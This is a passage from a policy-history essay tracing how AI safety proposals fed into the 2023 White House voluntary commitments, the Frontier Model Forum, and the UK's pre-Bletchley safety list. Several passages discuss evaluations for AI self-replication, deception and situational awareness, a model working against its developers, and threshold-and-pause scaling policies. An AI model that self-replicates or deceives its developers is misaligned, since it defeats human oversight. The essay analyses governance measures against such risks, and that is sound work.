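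| Severe risk that safeguards cannot reliably reduce | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture by itself | No release, protection against theft, and perhaps deletion |

A developer would repeat a short version of the assessment regularly, for example every three months, because new techniques can make an old model more capable. It would also keep the ability to withdraw a model quickly, which it loses by publishing the weights.

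This is much more specific than asking companies to test their models, but it includes no rule for which test results put a model in which row, so two companies could choose different rows based on the same results. The British list later included a request for thresholds specific enough that different observers would agree on whether a model had crossed them.

### From company practice to law

Anderljung and colleagues thought that voluntary promises were an important first step but would probably not be enough. They argued that advanced models needed their own rules because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, safeguards on a released model may fail, and a model's abilities can spread quickly to people beyond regulators' reach. In February 2023, Meta had let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. The following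 month, a Stanford group spent less than $600 training LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later research suggested that the imitation was less capable than ChatGPT.

They therefore proposed three "building blocks" for regulation. The first was a process for developing safety standards, involving experts and other interested groups. The second was a requirement for developers to register and report some of their work so that regulators could see what they were building, along with legal protection for whistleblowers. The third was a way to make companies comply. This could begin with voluntary certification, but a regulator might later need the power to fine companies or require licences.

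Most of the standards were practices that the survey's respondents had supported in May. Developers would assess risks thoroughly, let outside experts examine their models, tie release to the assessed risk, and respond to new information after release. Anderljung and colleagues added some stricter measures for the most advanced models, such as avoiding large jumps in capability, which had been one of the least popular items in the survey.

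They were more cautious about licensing than Muehlhauser. They thought a licence made sense only for the riskiest work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. Requiring one for the systems of the day, they thought, might be an excessive burden. A licence for release would resemble the approval a new medicine needs before sale. They also saw a case for licensing development, because someone could steal a model before its release, or a company might use a dangerous model internally without releasing it. American law similarly requires special certification for experimental aircraft, even for test flights.

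Any such law would have to define which models it covered. One option was a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations in training, perhaps more than any developer had yet used. But better methods let later developers get more capability from the same compute, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss more of the dangerous models. Anderljung and colleagues did not settle on a definition, and some of them disagreed with the one the paper uses.

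The paper's 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so people at three of the seven companies that signed the July commitments had helped write a case for regulation shortly before their employers made voluntary promises. The companies did not endorse the paper, and an author did not have to agree with every claim in it. The acknowledgements list Karnofsky, Muehlhauser and Anthropic's Jack Clark as having given comments or advice, which is direct evidence of a link between the funders' proposals and this more detailed version.

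The companies' involvement is also a reason for some suspicion. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned that rules based on the industry's expertise might favour the industry, and that licences could concentrate power in the companies that held them.

### What was circulating before July

*Frontier AI Regulation* came out only about two weeks before the July commitments. Officials were already talking to the companies in early May, so they probably did not wait for the finished paper before deciding what to ask for. But its authors had discussed a draft at a workshop, and many of its ideas had been circulating for months.

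Shevlane and colleagues thanked the participants in two events in February 2023, a discussion of their paper's topic and a one-day workshop on dangerous capability evaluations. Jade Leung of OpenAI helped organise the workshop and was later a lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*. By May, ARC's work on standards covered such evaluations, according to Schuett and colleagues. The White House could therefore have heard about these tests from a company well before July.

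Companies were also putting similar ideas to the government directly. In June, Anthropic submitted its *AI Accountability Policy Comment* (2023) to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US agency. Anthropic said there was no robust and comprehensive way to evaluate even current AI systems, and recommended developing evaluations and a framework for audits that government agencies could use.

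The Centre for the Governance of AI wrote directly to the White House. The Office of Science and Technology Policy was preparing a national AI strategy, and its *Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) invited public comments until 7 July. The Centre completed its reply that day, two weeks before the White House announced the commitments. In the reply, *National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2023) listed nearly the same duties for developers as *Frontier AI Regulation* and added compliance with cybersecurity standards. They thought that releasing the most advanced models, and perhaps developing them, might require a licence in future.

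The reply discusses compute more than any other subject that a voluntary promise could not cover. It recommends that developers report training runs above a certain size, and that companies selling computing power check the identity of their largest customers. It also calls for a larger budget for the agency that enforces American export controls on chips.

This letter proves that the Centre sent its programme to the White House before the commitments came out. The evidence that it changed the commitments is weaker, because the letter arrived late and answered a question about a different document.

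Wording offers another way to trace the ideas. These phrases are unusual enough to be worth looking for in the two government texts:

| Source | Phrases |
|---|---|
| *GPT-4 Technical Report*, March | "autonomously replicate", "risky emergent behaviors", "interactions with other systems", "vulnerability discovery and exploitation" |
| Schuett and colleagues, survey, May | "pre-deployment risk assessment", "dangerous capability evaluations", "third-party model audits" |
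| Shevlane and colleagues, May | "extreme risks", "alignment evaluations", "self-proliferation", "situational awareness" |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | "thorough risk assessments", "regulatory visibility", "intentional misuse or accident", "post-deployment enhancements" |
| Schuett and colleagues, reply to OSTP, July | "Know Your Customer", "more compute, more responsibility" |

The term "self-replicate" in the July commitments is closer to the wording of OpenAI's March report than to "self-proliferation", the term used in the May paper by Shevlane and colleagues. The White House's request to test "system interaction and tool use" also resembles the part of OpenAI's report that contains the chemistry experiment. OpenAI's report is therefore the more likely source for both items. The idea of self-replication is not unique to AI safety, since OpenAI traced it back to the Morris worm,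 a program that copied itself across computers in 1988.

The British list matches *Frontier AI Regulation* more closely. The UK government defined dangerous capabilities as abilities to cause significant harm "due to intentional misuse or accident", and Anderljung and colleagues described severe harms as "resulting from intentional misuse or accident". They published their first version in July, more than three months before the British list, so officials had time to read it. But they were still revising the paper in November, so the match is good evidence of influence only if the July version already contained the phrase.

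## The White House commitments, May to September 2023

The July commitments seem to have started as an assignment from the White House. When the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI visited on 4 May 2023, officials gave their companies until the end of the month to show what they were prepared to do to make AI safe, secure and transparent. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told the story at the World Economic Forum in Davos, according to FedScoop's *Microsoft's Brad Smith said AI 'homework' from White House helped speed pace*. Microsoft submitted a first draft on a Sunday. On a call the next morning, Arati Prabhakar, then director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, congratulated Smith on being first but gave him a grade of "Incomplete".

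Smith thought the method had saved time, because officials usually demand something and the industry usually replies that it isn't practical. His account suggests that companies wrote the first text and officials then asked for more. But it makes both Microsoft and the officials look good, and Prabhakar was on the same panel when Smith gave it. Smith did not say what Microsoft had offered or what the officials found missing.

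### Who wrote the text

Ben Buchanan, who became the White House special adviser on AI in June 2023, gave a similar but less detailed account a year later on a podcast by the Washington AI Network (2024). He said officials discussed the need for voluntary commitments with the chief executives in May, then worked on the text with the companies, which came back with their promises in July. The only idea whose origin he explained was the public reports on each new model, which he described as a big idea from civil society.

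Tech Policy Press' *Unpacking the Goals of Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute* credits Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, with securing the commitments. In Sidecar's podcast interview *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*, Reed said rival companies needed the government's help because the law does not let them settle common practices among themselves, so the White House became "the table they could gather around". He recalled that the companies were eager because they wanted people to trust their products.

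In June, Gulf News reported, chief of staff Jeff Zients said that regulation could be slow and that "we cannot afford to wait a year or two".

None of these accounts shows who proposed the clause on self-replication or who chose the words about model weights. If companies wrote the first drafts, their own staff were probably an important route for safety ideas. Employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had helped write Shevlane and colleagues' paper on dangerous capabilities, which came out in the same month as the homework. A policy officer at any of these companies could have used colleagues' work to answer much of the White House's question.

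Officials also heard from other people. Vice President Harris met consumer protection, labour and civil rights leaders in July, and Prabhakar said in Davos that the administration had talked to small companies, unions and academics. The Washington Examiner's *Barack Obama has been working for months to shape the White House's AI approach* reports that Obama joined several conversations about AI rules with Zients and Reed at Biden's request. Buchanan, an academic who worked on AI and cybersecurity, hardly needed a company to tell him about the dangers. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that he had come from a Georgetown University centre that Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely at the time.

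### The eight commitments and their possible sources

Most of the commitments have at least one plausible source outside moderate safety writing.

| What the companies promised | Closest earlier safety proposal | Other possible sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Test models, partly with outside experts | Dangerous capability evaluations (Shevlane and colleagues) | OpenAI's tests of GPT-4; national security officials; research on bias |
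| 2. Share information about risks with other companies and governments | Muehlhauser's antitrust exemption and incident reports | The NIST risk framework; Reed's "table" |
| 3. Protect unreleased model weights | Security proposals by Karnofsky and Muehlhauser | Trade secrecy; fear of foreign spies |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report faults | Bounties for dangerous capabilities (Schuett and colleagues) | Bug bounties in software security |
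| 5. Label AI-generated sound and images | None close | AI ethics work; Biden's worry about fakes |
| 6. Publish reports on what models can and cannot do | Publication of outside test results (Anderljung and colleagues) | Civil society; existing company reports |
| 7. Research bias, privacy and other societal risks | Muehlhauser's funding for safety research | AI ethics work; campaigns for privacy and child safety |
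| 8. Build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | None close | The companies' own plans; the administration's wider goals |

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the risk framework in January 2023 after months of talks with industry and others. It is voluntary and covers AI in general. Morrison Foerster's *AI Leaders Commit to White House Supported Guidelines* describes the commitments as corresponding with it, and the second commitment names it as an example of a shared standard. The framework is a plausible source for the commitments' general approach and their material on bias and privacy.

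It explains the focus on weapons and stolen models less well. Ee and O'Brien observed in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that documents such as the NIST framework often place national security alongside privacy and fairness, while the July commitments emphasize it.

President Biden probably had a large influence on the fifth commitment. Reed recalled that deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images of real people) "scared the heck out of him". Buchanan remembered Biden describing a fake of himself that he could not tell from the real thing, and calling it a catalyst. The companies promised watermarks or records of origin for AI-generated sound and images, plus tools to check whether something came from their systems. They left out text, which is harder to watermark. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that people could therefore still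 run disinformation campaigns with unlabelled AI writing. The drafters also exempted anything plainly artificial, such as the default voice of an AI assistant.

The sixth commitment seems to have added a safety idea to a reporting format that other people had developed. Buchanan said the reports are sometimes called model cards. The companies agreed to cover fairness and bias in them, as well as their own safety evaluations, including results on dangerous capabilities that they could responsibly publish.

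The seventh commitment has bias and privacy in its title, and its text adds child protection and "advancing AI safety research" without further detail. Reed had helped write California's privacy law before he returned to the White House, so he may have cared about this commitment, but he did not say so in the interview.

In the eighth commitment, the companies promised to build frontier systems. It is the only commitment about whether to build such systems at all, and it also covers education and training for students and workers. Nothing in Muehlhauser's or Karnofsky's advice to governments resembles it, and Muehlhauser had doubts about public support that might bring powerful AI sooner.

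### Tests for weapons, hacking and self-replication

The companies agreed to pay "significant attention" to five subjects when they tested a model before a major release. They would check whether the model made biological, chemical or radiological weapons easier to design, obtain or use, and whether it helped people find and exploit weaknesses in software. They would also check what it could do when connected to tools or physical machinery, whether it could copy itself, and whether it was biased.

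The question about weapons resembles the one in Karnofsky's later example of an amateur with a malicious plan, since both ask how much easier a model makes the job. But the worry was already common in Washington. Two senators had proposed a bill to examine whether AI could help people develop biological weapons, and senior cybersecurity officials had warned that attackers might use future models to plan their operations. A White House official could have asked for both tests without reading anything by the moderates.

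The drafters qualified the test for hacking by noting that hacking abilities could be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A company that found its model was good at hacking could therefore have presented this as a feature, sometimes correctly.

Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous capabilities in May, and only three have a close counterpart in the July tests: hacking, weapons and self-proliferation. Persuasion, political strategy, deception, long-term planning, building new AI systems and situational awareness have none, although a company might have covered persuasion under misuse or societal risks. Deception and situational awareness matter most if the model itself may work against its developers. The self-replication test is the only one of the five July tests that clearly applies to that scenario.

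The commitments put "self-replicate" in quotation marks and gave no reason for testing for it, so readers unfamiliar with the safety literature would have had trouble seeing why it appeared alongside nerve agents and biased hiring software. OpenAI's March report on GPT-4 remains the most likely source, and OpenAI was one of the four companies asked for drafts. But Smith described only Microsoft's draft, so the evidence that the item came from OpenAI is circumstantial.

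The first commitment probably changed little for some companies. Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies* points out that the signatories already red-teamed their models before release, and that the text has no detail about what the tests would involve or who would run them. Robert Seamans, of New York University's business school, also thought companies were probably already doing some of what they had promised.

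Ee and O'Brien noticed that the companies did not promise to let outsiders test the final version of a model just before release. A company could satisfy the clause by letting outsiders test an earlier version and then changing it, a problem ARC had encountered with GPT-4. The companies also promised this testing only for major public releases, whereas Shevlane and colleagues had wanted tests during training, and sometimes before a company's own programmers used a model.

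### Protection of unreleased weights

Under the third commitment, the most concrete of the eight, each company would limit access to its model weights to people whose jobs required it, run a programme to detect disloyal or careless insiders, and store and use the weights in a secure environment. Muehlhauser had asked for much the same in April, but he wanted the law to require it and to expressly cover physical security and the training period.

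The standard of protection is less impressive. The companies promised a programme against insider threats that was consistent with how they protected their most valuable trade secrets. This standard depended on each company's existing practices, regardless of who might attack it. A company with ordinary commercial security could have kept its promise and still lost its model to the kind of state-backed thief that worried Karnofsky.

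Officials had their own reasons to want this clause. Ee and O'Brien recounted that Paul Nakasone, the head of the National Security Agency, and Nathaniel Fick, the American ambassador for cyberspace, had warned that adversaries such as China might try to steal leading companies' models. The White House adviser Anne Neuberger said the government had already briefed the leading laboratories on cybersecurity. The officials' concern about theft makes it even harder to tell whose argument led to the clause.

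The clause covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights, so a company that published its weights on purpose did not violate it. The White House added in its fact sheet that companies should release weights only when they intended to and had considered the security risks, but neither document contains a rule for deciding when to release them. Meta had published some of its most advanced models for anyone to download and modify, while most of the other signatories were more reluctant to do so. Ee and O'Brien were not surprised that the seven companies had failed to agree on when to release weights.

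### Which models counted

Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) explains that the scope clause limited several promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", meaning the next generation. The clause applied to the promises about testing, model weights, bounties, labels and public reports, but not to those about information sharing and research.

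The companies' promises to red-team new models, publish reports on them and guard their weights did not cover a model that was only as capable as GPT-4. If Inflection had released such a chatbot in August 2023, it would have been exempt, even though it would have been one of the strongest models in the world and could presumably have given a criminal any help that GPT-4 could. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed this out three days after the announcement. It added that narrow systems also seemed to be exempt, since a specialised model might be better than anything else at designing viruses without being more powerful "overall".

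The clause even excluded GPT-4. OpenAI had never published GPT-4's weights, but the third commitment covered only models more powerful than GPT-4. Read literally, the commitment covered the weights of models the companies had not yet released, but not those of the best models they were already selling.

It is also unclear what "current" meant. If it meant July 2023, the commitments would cover more and more models as ordinary systems overtook GPT-4. If it meant the date of each release, they would cover only models that beat every rival. The White House did not name a measure of power either, such as the amount of compute that Muehlhauser had suggested.

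CNAS connected the scope clause with *Frontier AI Regulation*, which two of its staff had helped to write, and agreed that the most advanced models were an important category to regulate. The idea of singling them out does seem to come from that literature. Anderljung and colleagues had wanted special rules for such models because dangerous new abilities might appear there first. That is a good reason to test them for weapons risks, but a poor one for exempting older image generators from labelling, since people could already make convincing fakes, as Biden had found. Under the July text, a company had no duty to label pictures from a system no better than DALL-E 2.

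Reporters who had a draft before the announcement described a wider scope than the final text. According to Gulf News, the draft covered "the most powerful existing AI models" as well as more capable future ones. If that description was accurate, someone narrowed the clause very late, and no public account identifies them. Alternatively, the reporters may have loosely paraphrased a confusing sentence.

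### Muehlhauser's list against the text

Measured against Muehlhauser's twelve ideas, the July commitments keep none in full. Five appear in a weaker form and seven are absent.

| Muehlhauser's idea | Score | What the July commitments contain |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Export controls on frontier models, and limits on API access | Absent | Companies may publish weights if they choose |
| 2. Security features on chips | Absent | Nothing about chips |
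| 3. Tracking of chips, and licences for large clusters | Absent | Nothing about compute |
| 4. Licences to develop frontier models | Absent | Public reports on released models, but no need for permission |
| 5. Strict information security | Weakened | Voluntary protection for the unreleased weights of models in scope |
| 6. Safety tests, partly by an independent auditor | Weakened | Voluntary tests that draw on outside experts |
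| 7. Public funding for alignment, interpretability and testing research | Weakened | Companies' own research on interpretability, robustness and testing, with no sums |
| 8. Public funding for defensive security research | Absent | Support for AI that combats cyber threats, but no research on protecting models |
| 9. An antitrust exemption for safety work | Weakened | A forum for cooperation, without legal protection |
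| 10. Incident reports to a regulator | Weakened | Sharing of information about risks, with no duty to report an accident |
| 11. Clearer liability for harm | Absent | Nothing |
| 12. Rapid shutdown of clusters and training runs | Absent | Nothing |

Some of these scores are debatable. The eighth idea could be scored more generously as weakened, since Muehlhauser thought even broad funding for security would help, and the ninth more strictly as absent, because the commitments changed no law. But Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might ease other researchers' concern that antitrust law could limit cooperation on safety. Reed's account of the "table" suggests that the negotiations themselves served part of the same purpose.

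None of Muehlhauser's twelve ideas survived in full, but that means little because he wrote them all for governments rather than companies. It is more informative to look at what the companies could have promised but didn't. The companies didn't agree to install emergency power switches in their data centres, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft all run very large ones. Nor did they agree to keep the weights of their most powerful models private, even just until they had tested them.

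Licensing was missing for a different reason. On the day of the announcement, Smith wrote in a blog post that Microsoft supported a "licensing regime for highly capable models" (O'Brien and Miller, 2023, *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft*, Associated Press). So at least one signatory was publicly willing to go further than the joint text. A list signed by seven competitors tends to contain only what the least willing of them can accept, which may explain several of the gaps.

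### No threshold, no pause and no auditor

Suppose a company had kept the first commitment and found that its new model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. It would have had to publish an account of its testing procedures and as much of the results as it responsibly could. None of the eight commitments would have stopped it from then releasing the model. The White House wrote in its introduction that companies must make sure products are safe before the public gets them, but it did not define "safe".

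Karnofsky's February template was meant for this case, but the July text has no such risk threshold. Ee and O'Brien pointed out that the text doesn't even set a procedure, such as a duty to show senior managers the test results before they decide on a release.

The absence is a little surprising, because Karnofsky had reported interest from several laboratories in February, and Anthropic published a policy built on thresholds in September. At least one of the seven companies was probably working on the idea during the negotiations. Perhaps nobody proposed it to the White House, or perhaps another company refused. The public accounts of the drafting do not establish why it was left out.

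The commitments also contain no promise to pause. Company staff had mostly supported a conditional promise in the survey by Schuett and colleagues that spring. Officials may have been more reluctant than the companies. When an interviewer asked Buchanan in 2024 whether the government would set limits on frontier models, he replied that he did not want to be "unduly limiting the potential of AI". He was talking mainly about the later executive order, but it is hard to imagine he wanted a pause the year before.

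The companies agreed to draw on "independent domain experts" for their tests. This was weaker than Muehlhauser's proposal, under which an auditor would have had to meet certain criteria. A company could choose the experts itself, pay them and decide how much to show them. O'Brien and Miller wrote that the commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

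No one was responsible for checking whether the companies kept their word. Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) found no metrics or benchmarks in the commitments, and the White House could not give a timeline for company progress reports or outside checks. Zients told NPR that the government would "use every lever" it had, but there was no exact plan for dealing with a company that broke a promise (Michigan Public, 2023).

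Buchanan later gave a better answer. He said the companies had made their promises to the public as well as to the President, and had to publish long reports on their tests, so anyone could hold them to account. His interviewer objected that people don't even read their privacy settings. Buchanan granted that, but thought these reports had received much more attention. Public checking works reasonably well for labels and reports, because outsiders can see whether they exist, but it hardly works for the security of model weights, because companies have good reasons to keep the details secret.

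### The critics and the White House's reply

Much of the criticism came from people with little interest in AI catastrophe. Emily Bender, a linguist who co-wrote Stochastic Parrots, told Tech Brew (2023) that the commitments did not sound like "grounded thinking about actual risks". She suspected that they rested on a fantasy in which language models lead to a machine that takes over, though they contained almost none of the stronger proposals from people worried about catastrophe. Her suspicion fits the clause on self-replication quite well, but not the clauses on bias, privacy or labels, some of which resemble what she and her co-authors had asked for.

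Axios listed subjects that the negotiators had left out altogether, including the data that companies use for training, payment for the people who created it, and the effect of AI on jobs. None of these was a priority for the moderates either. Quartz could not find out how the White House had chosen the seven companies. James Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, doubted that technology companies would keep a voluntary pledge, and mentioned a decade of "lip service" over social media. (Reed went to work for Steyer's organisation in 2025.)

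Some commentators also worried that the promises would take the place of a law. Axios thought they fell far short of several bills then before Congress and might give politicians an excuse to delay. Ee and O'Brien, who were much more sympathetic, were also unsure whether the commitments would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and wrote that managing the risks would take new laws, oversight and enforcement. Prabhakar promised "waves of action", and an official told reporters that the administration was in touch with Congress and that the commitments did not remove the need for legislation. The companies intended their promises to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force.

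This was partly a matter of legal power. Reed later said that the administration could not exceed its authority, even by executive order. Brandie Nonnecke, a policy researcher at Berkeley, admitted in *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer* (2023) that it was easy to call the promises too weak, too vague and too late. Tech Brew had reported the week before that she did not expect much from them. She and Bender both put more hope in the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which had opened an investigation into OpenAI in July.

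In October, Biden signed an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a wartime law, to make companies report their safety tests to the government. Buchanan described the order as building on the commitments, but pointed out that it did not limit what companies could develop.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The companies promised in July to set up or join a forum to develop shared safety standards. Five days after the announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the "safe and responsible development of frontier AI models". These four companies had also come to the White House in May. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not founders.

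The forum planned to identify good practices and enable independent, standardised evaluations. Standard tests would have addressed one of the largest gaps in the July text, since companies that choose their own tests can hardly compare results. The quick launch suggests that the four companies had planned the forum during the negotiations, so the second commitment may partly describe something they already intended to do.

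The forum's members were free to decide how much to share. Under the commitment, a forum "can facilitate" the exchange of information about new capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards, which is much weaker than requiring members to report them. Muehlhauser had wanted such reports, including those about near misses, to go to a regulator. In an industry forum, a company that reports an accident discloses it to its competitors.

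### The September round

On 12 September, Raimondo and Zients hosted eight more companies at the White House: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. Nvidia and IBM both signed this time. In July, Bender had guessed that they were missing because they were less inclined to talk about artificial general intelligence.

The announcement repeated the July promises almost word for word, but the companies signed a different text. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) covers any generative model that is more powerful overall than the company's own previous best. The July wording would have committed most of the newcomers to very little, because a company like Adobe or Salesforce was unlikely to build a model stronger than GPT-4 soon. Under the new wording, if Cohere built a language model that beat its previous best but was weaker than GPT-4, it had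 to test the model and report on it. Microsoft or Meta could have released the same model under the July text without doing either.

In other respects the September text is looser. The companies would test for weapons, hacking and self-replication only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This is sensible for an image generator, which won't replicate itself, but it also lets each company decide which tests are relevant before running them. Testing and information sharing now had to be consistent with privacy law and the companies' contracts, and a new sentence in the introduction recognises that different companies have different responsibilities. The public record does not show who asked for these changes, but they look like requests from companies that sell software to other businesses and have many contracts to honour.

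The laboratories could not have carried out Muehlhauser's ideas about chips alone. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, signed the commitments in September, but the text contains nothing about chips. Nvidia made the same promises about its models as the other companies.

In July 2024, Apple became the sixteenth company to sign the commitments, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

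## The British list and the Bletchley summit, May to November 2023

On 24 May 2023, less than three weeks after American officials had asked four companies for drafts, the British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to the government, they discussed dangers ranging from disinformation to existential threats, and voluntary measures that the laboratories were considering. Because the companies were discussing much the same subject in London and Washington, some similarities between the two documents may come from those conversations rather than from anything officials read.

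In June, Sunak announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. A technology investor later gave a UK parliamentary committee one reason for holding it in 2023. OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million training GPT-4, and the investor expected companies to release models costing 10 to 100 times as much the next year.

By September the government had chosen five objectives for the summit, listed in UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). One was to work out what individual organisations should do to make frontier AI safer. That month Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading companies to publish their safety policies. The government released the answers on 27 October, arranged under the same nine headings as the British list. Six companies answered in time for the announcement and Inflection joined late. These were the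 same seven companies that had made the July commitments.

### Six processes from July and three new ones

UK government officials arranged 42 practices under the nine headings. They acknowledged that six of the headings correspond to the July commitments. Testing, security, fault reports from outsiders, labels and research on risks each kept its own heading. The officials combined the American promises to share information about dangers and to publish reports on new models under one heading, presumably because both concern what a company should tell other people.

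The British list left out the eighth July promise, to build AI that would help with society's greatest challenges. A catalogue of safety measures had no obvious place for it. The government still promoted such uses of AI: one of the summit's five objectives was to show what safe AI could do for the world, and ministers announced a £100 million fund for AI in the life sciences at around the same time. The omission is therefore poor evidence that the moderates had made anyone in London less keen on building powerful systems.

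Most of the inherited processes became more detailed. In July, the companies had promised to label only sound and images. British officials also wanted research on watermarks for text, and suggested searchable databases for checking whether a model had produced something. They admitted that people could get around any of the known methods. The security section covers buildings, staff, suppliers, training data and users' prompts as well as model weights. Muehlhauser had asked for physical security in April, but officials had little need for his list here, because two British security agencies had already published guidance, and the section repeatedly refers companies to it.

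Two of the three new processes were also fairly familiar. One was preventing misuse, for which officials suggested filters on users' requests and models' answers, identity checks for some customers, and rehearsals for withdrawing a model in an emergency. Companies were already doing some of this. Anthropic, for example, was using a model to detect harmful requests when it published its scaling policy in September (Anthropic, 2023).

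The other concerned training data. Companies would search it for private information, abusive or biased material, and anything that might give a model dangerous abilities, such as instructions for making weapons. They might then remove some of this material, though officials warned that a model can sometimes work out what a company has left out.

Responsible capability scaling was the third new process and the main addition from moderate safety writing. Officials listed it first, although they noted that the order did not reflect importance.

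### How responsible capability scaling works

The process consists of seven practices:

| Practice | What a company would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the danger before building a model and again before releasing it, using tests, experience with earlier models and expert forecasts, then keep watching |
| Risk thresholds | Decide in advance which results would be unacceptable, and describe them precisely enough for others to check |
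| Protections for each threshold | Promise to go ahead only with particular protections in place, then assess the risk that remains |
| Different protections at different stages | Distinguish further training, internal use, public release, internet access and publication of the weights, and try reversible steps first |
| Preparations to pause | Be ready to stop training or reduce customers' access if a model reaches a threshold before the protections are ready |
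| Information sharing | Tell governments and other companies how it assesses and reduces risk |
| Accountability | Have the board approve the policy, name the people responsible for key decisions and let outsiders verify that the company follows it |

The July commitments had contained nothing like the thresholds, the conditional promise or the pause.

Officials applied the method to smaller harms than the moderates usually had in mind. Their example of a threshold was a model that significantly increased the risk of cyberattacks or fraud. They also suggested that a company might accept a risk once it was "as low as reasonably practicable", a phrase British regulators had long used about dangerous workplaces. Someone in government had evidently connected the new idea with ordinary safety regulation, where regulators normally decide in advance how much risk is tolerable.

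Anthropic's policy of 19 September illustrates the method better than the British list, which has no numbers. Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels, based loosely on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It put Claude 2, its best model at the time, at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs that it could replicate itself.

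Suppose Anthropic is training a successor to Claude 2. It tests the model each time effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in training methods) grows fourfold, and also every three months, in case better tools or further training have made the model more capable. The testers give the model tasks it would have to manage to acquire resources and survive without human help, with 10 attempts at each. One success counts as a pass, because a model that succeeds one time in 10 could probably become much more reliable with a little more work. If the model passes half the tasks, it has crossed the threshold.

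Anthropic must then check that its security meets level 3, which requires that criminals and terrorists be unlikely to steal the weights and that even a state could steal them only at significant expense. It must also have limited access to details of its training methods to staff who need them, defined level 4, and written tests for it. If all this is ready, training continues.

Anthropic pauses training and investigates if it isn't ready. If the test was oversensitive, the company designs a better one and amends its policy before resuming. If the model really is close to level 3, training stays paused until the protections exist. If the model has already gone beyond level 3, Anthropic locks down the weights immediately and its senior executives consider deleting them.

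Releasing the finished model is a separate decision. The model could be released only if world-class experts spent dozens of hours on each dangerous subject and failed to get its help with a catastrophic attack.

All of this depends on the tests giving warning early enough. Anthropic aimed to design tests that a model would fail at about one-sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous. A model that narrowly passed one test could have four times as much compute by the next, but it would still be below the dangerous level. This holds only if abilities grow fairly smoothly with compute, since a sudden jump could use up the whole margin between two tests.

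There is also a conflict of interest, because the company that wants to resume training decides whether its test was oversensitive. Anthropic appointed an officer to report to its board every quarter on how well it was following the policy. The British practice on accountability goes a little further by suggesting independent audits.

### Where the idea came from

The immediate source was ARC's evaluation team, ARC Evals, which later became METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published on 26 September 2023, credits Paul Christiano with much of the content and design, and Karnofsky and a colleague with help on framing and language. It divides a good policy into limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability, all of which have close counterparts among the seven British practices. On its website, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals for originating the framework that inspired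 its own policy. That policy also mentions "emerging government policy proposals" in the UK, the EU and the United States, so Anthropic may have drawn ideas from officials as well.

The chronology suggests that the British government learned of responsible scaling while people were still developing the idea. METR's page cited a speech in which Donelan had already discussed it, although METR revised the page in October and might have added the citation then. Donelan also sent her request to the companies in September. If the request already contained all nine headings, officials had adopted the concept before anyone could have studied Anthropic's policy for more than a few days. On the day that policy took effect, a minister told Parliament that Christiano would advise the government's Frontier AI Taskforce.

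The final British text nevertheless uses some of Anthropic's vocabulary. Both documents describe a danger of "overshooting" a threshold, and both recommend a "buffer" that triggers action at an intentionally lower level. METR had wanted limits based on "specific observations", and British officials asked for "specific, testable observations". These phrases are unusual in AI policy. Together with the dates and the thanks to ARC, they are strong evidence that the moderates supplied this part of the British list.

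METR had designed responsible scaling policies as a first step that worried laboratories could take by themselves, not as a framework for governments, and it expected voluntary promises to be insufficient. On 26 October, the day before the British list came out, METR rewrote a paragraph on its page because readers feared the original might seem to present such policies as a good substitute for regulation.

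### What changed from the American wording

British officials replaced the White House's "self-replicate" with METR's term, "autonomous replication and adaptation". METR had explained that the two terms referred to the same thing, so the change added little to the test, but it is good evidence of what officials had been reading or whom they had been talking to.

The British list also oddly classes the self-copying test under controllability, meaning a model's tendency to use its abilities in ways that neither users nor developers want. ARC's tests measured whether a model could copy itself, not whether it would do so unprompted, a distinction that Shevlane and colleagues had carefully drawn.

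Deception, which the July commitments don't mention, was a more substantial addition. British officials wanted companies to test whether a model could lie effectively or talk people into costly actions. This added two more of the dangerous capabilities from Shevlane and colleagues' paper. Officials could see the point of such a test without believing that a model might deceive its own developers, because a fraudster could use the same skill. The British list still left out situational awareness, which is harder to explain without that scenario.

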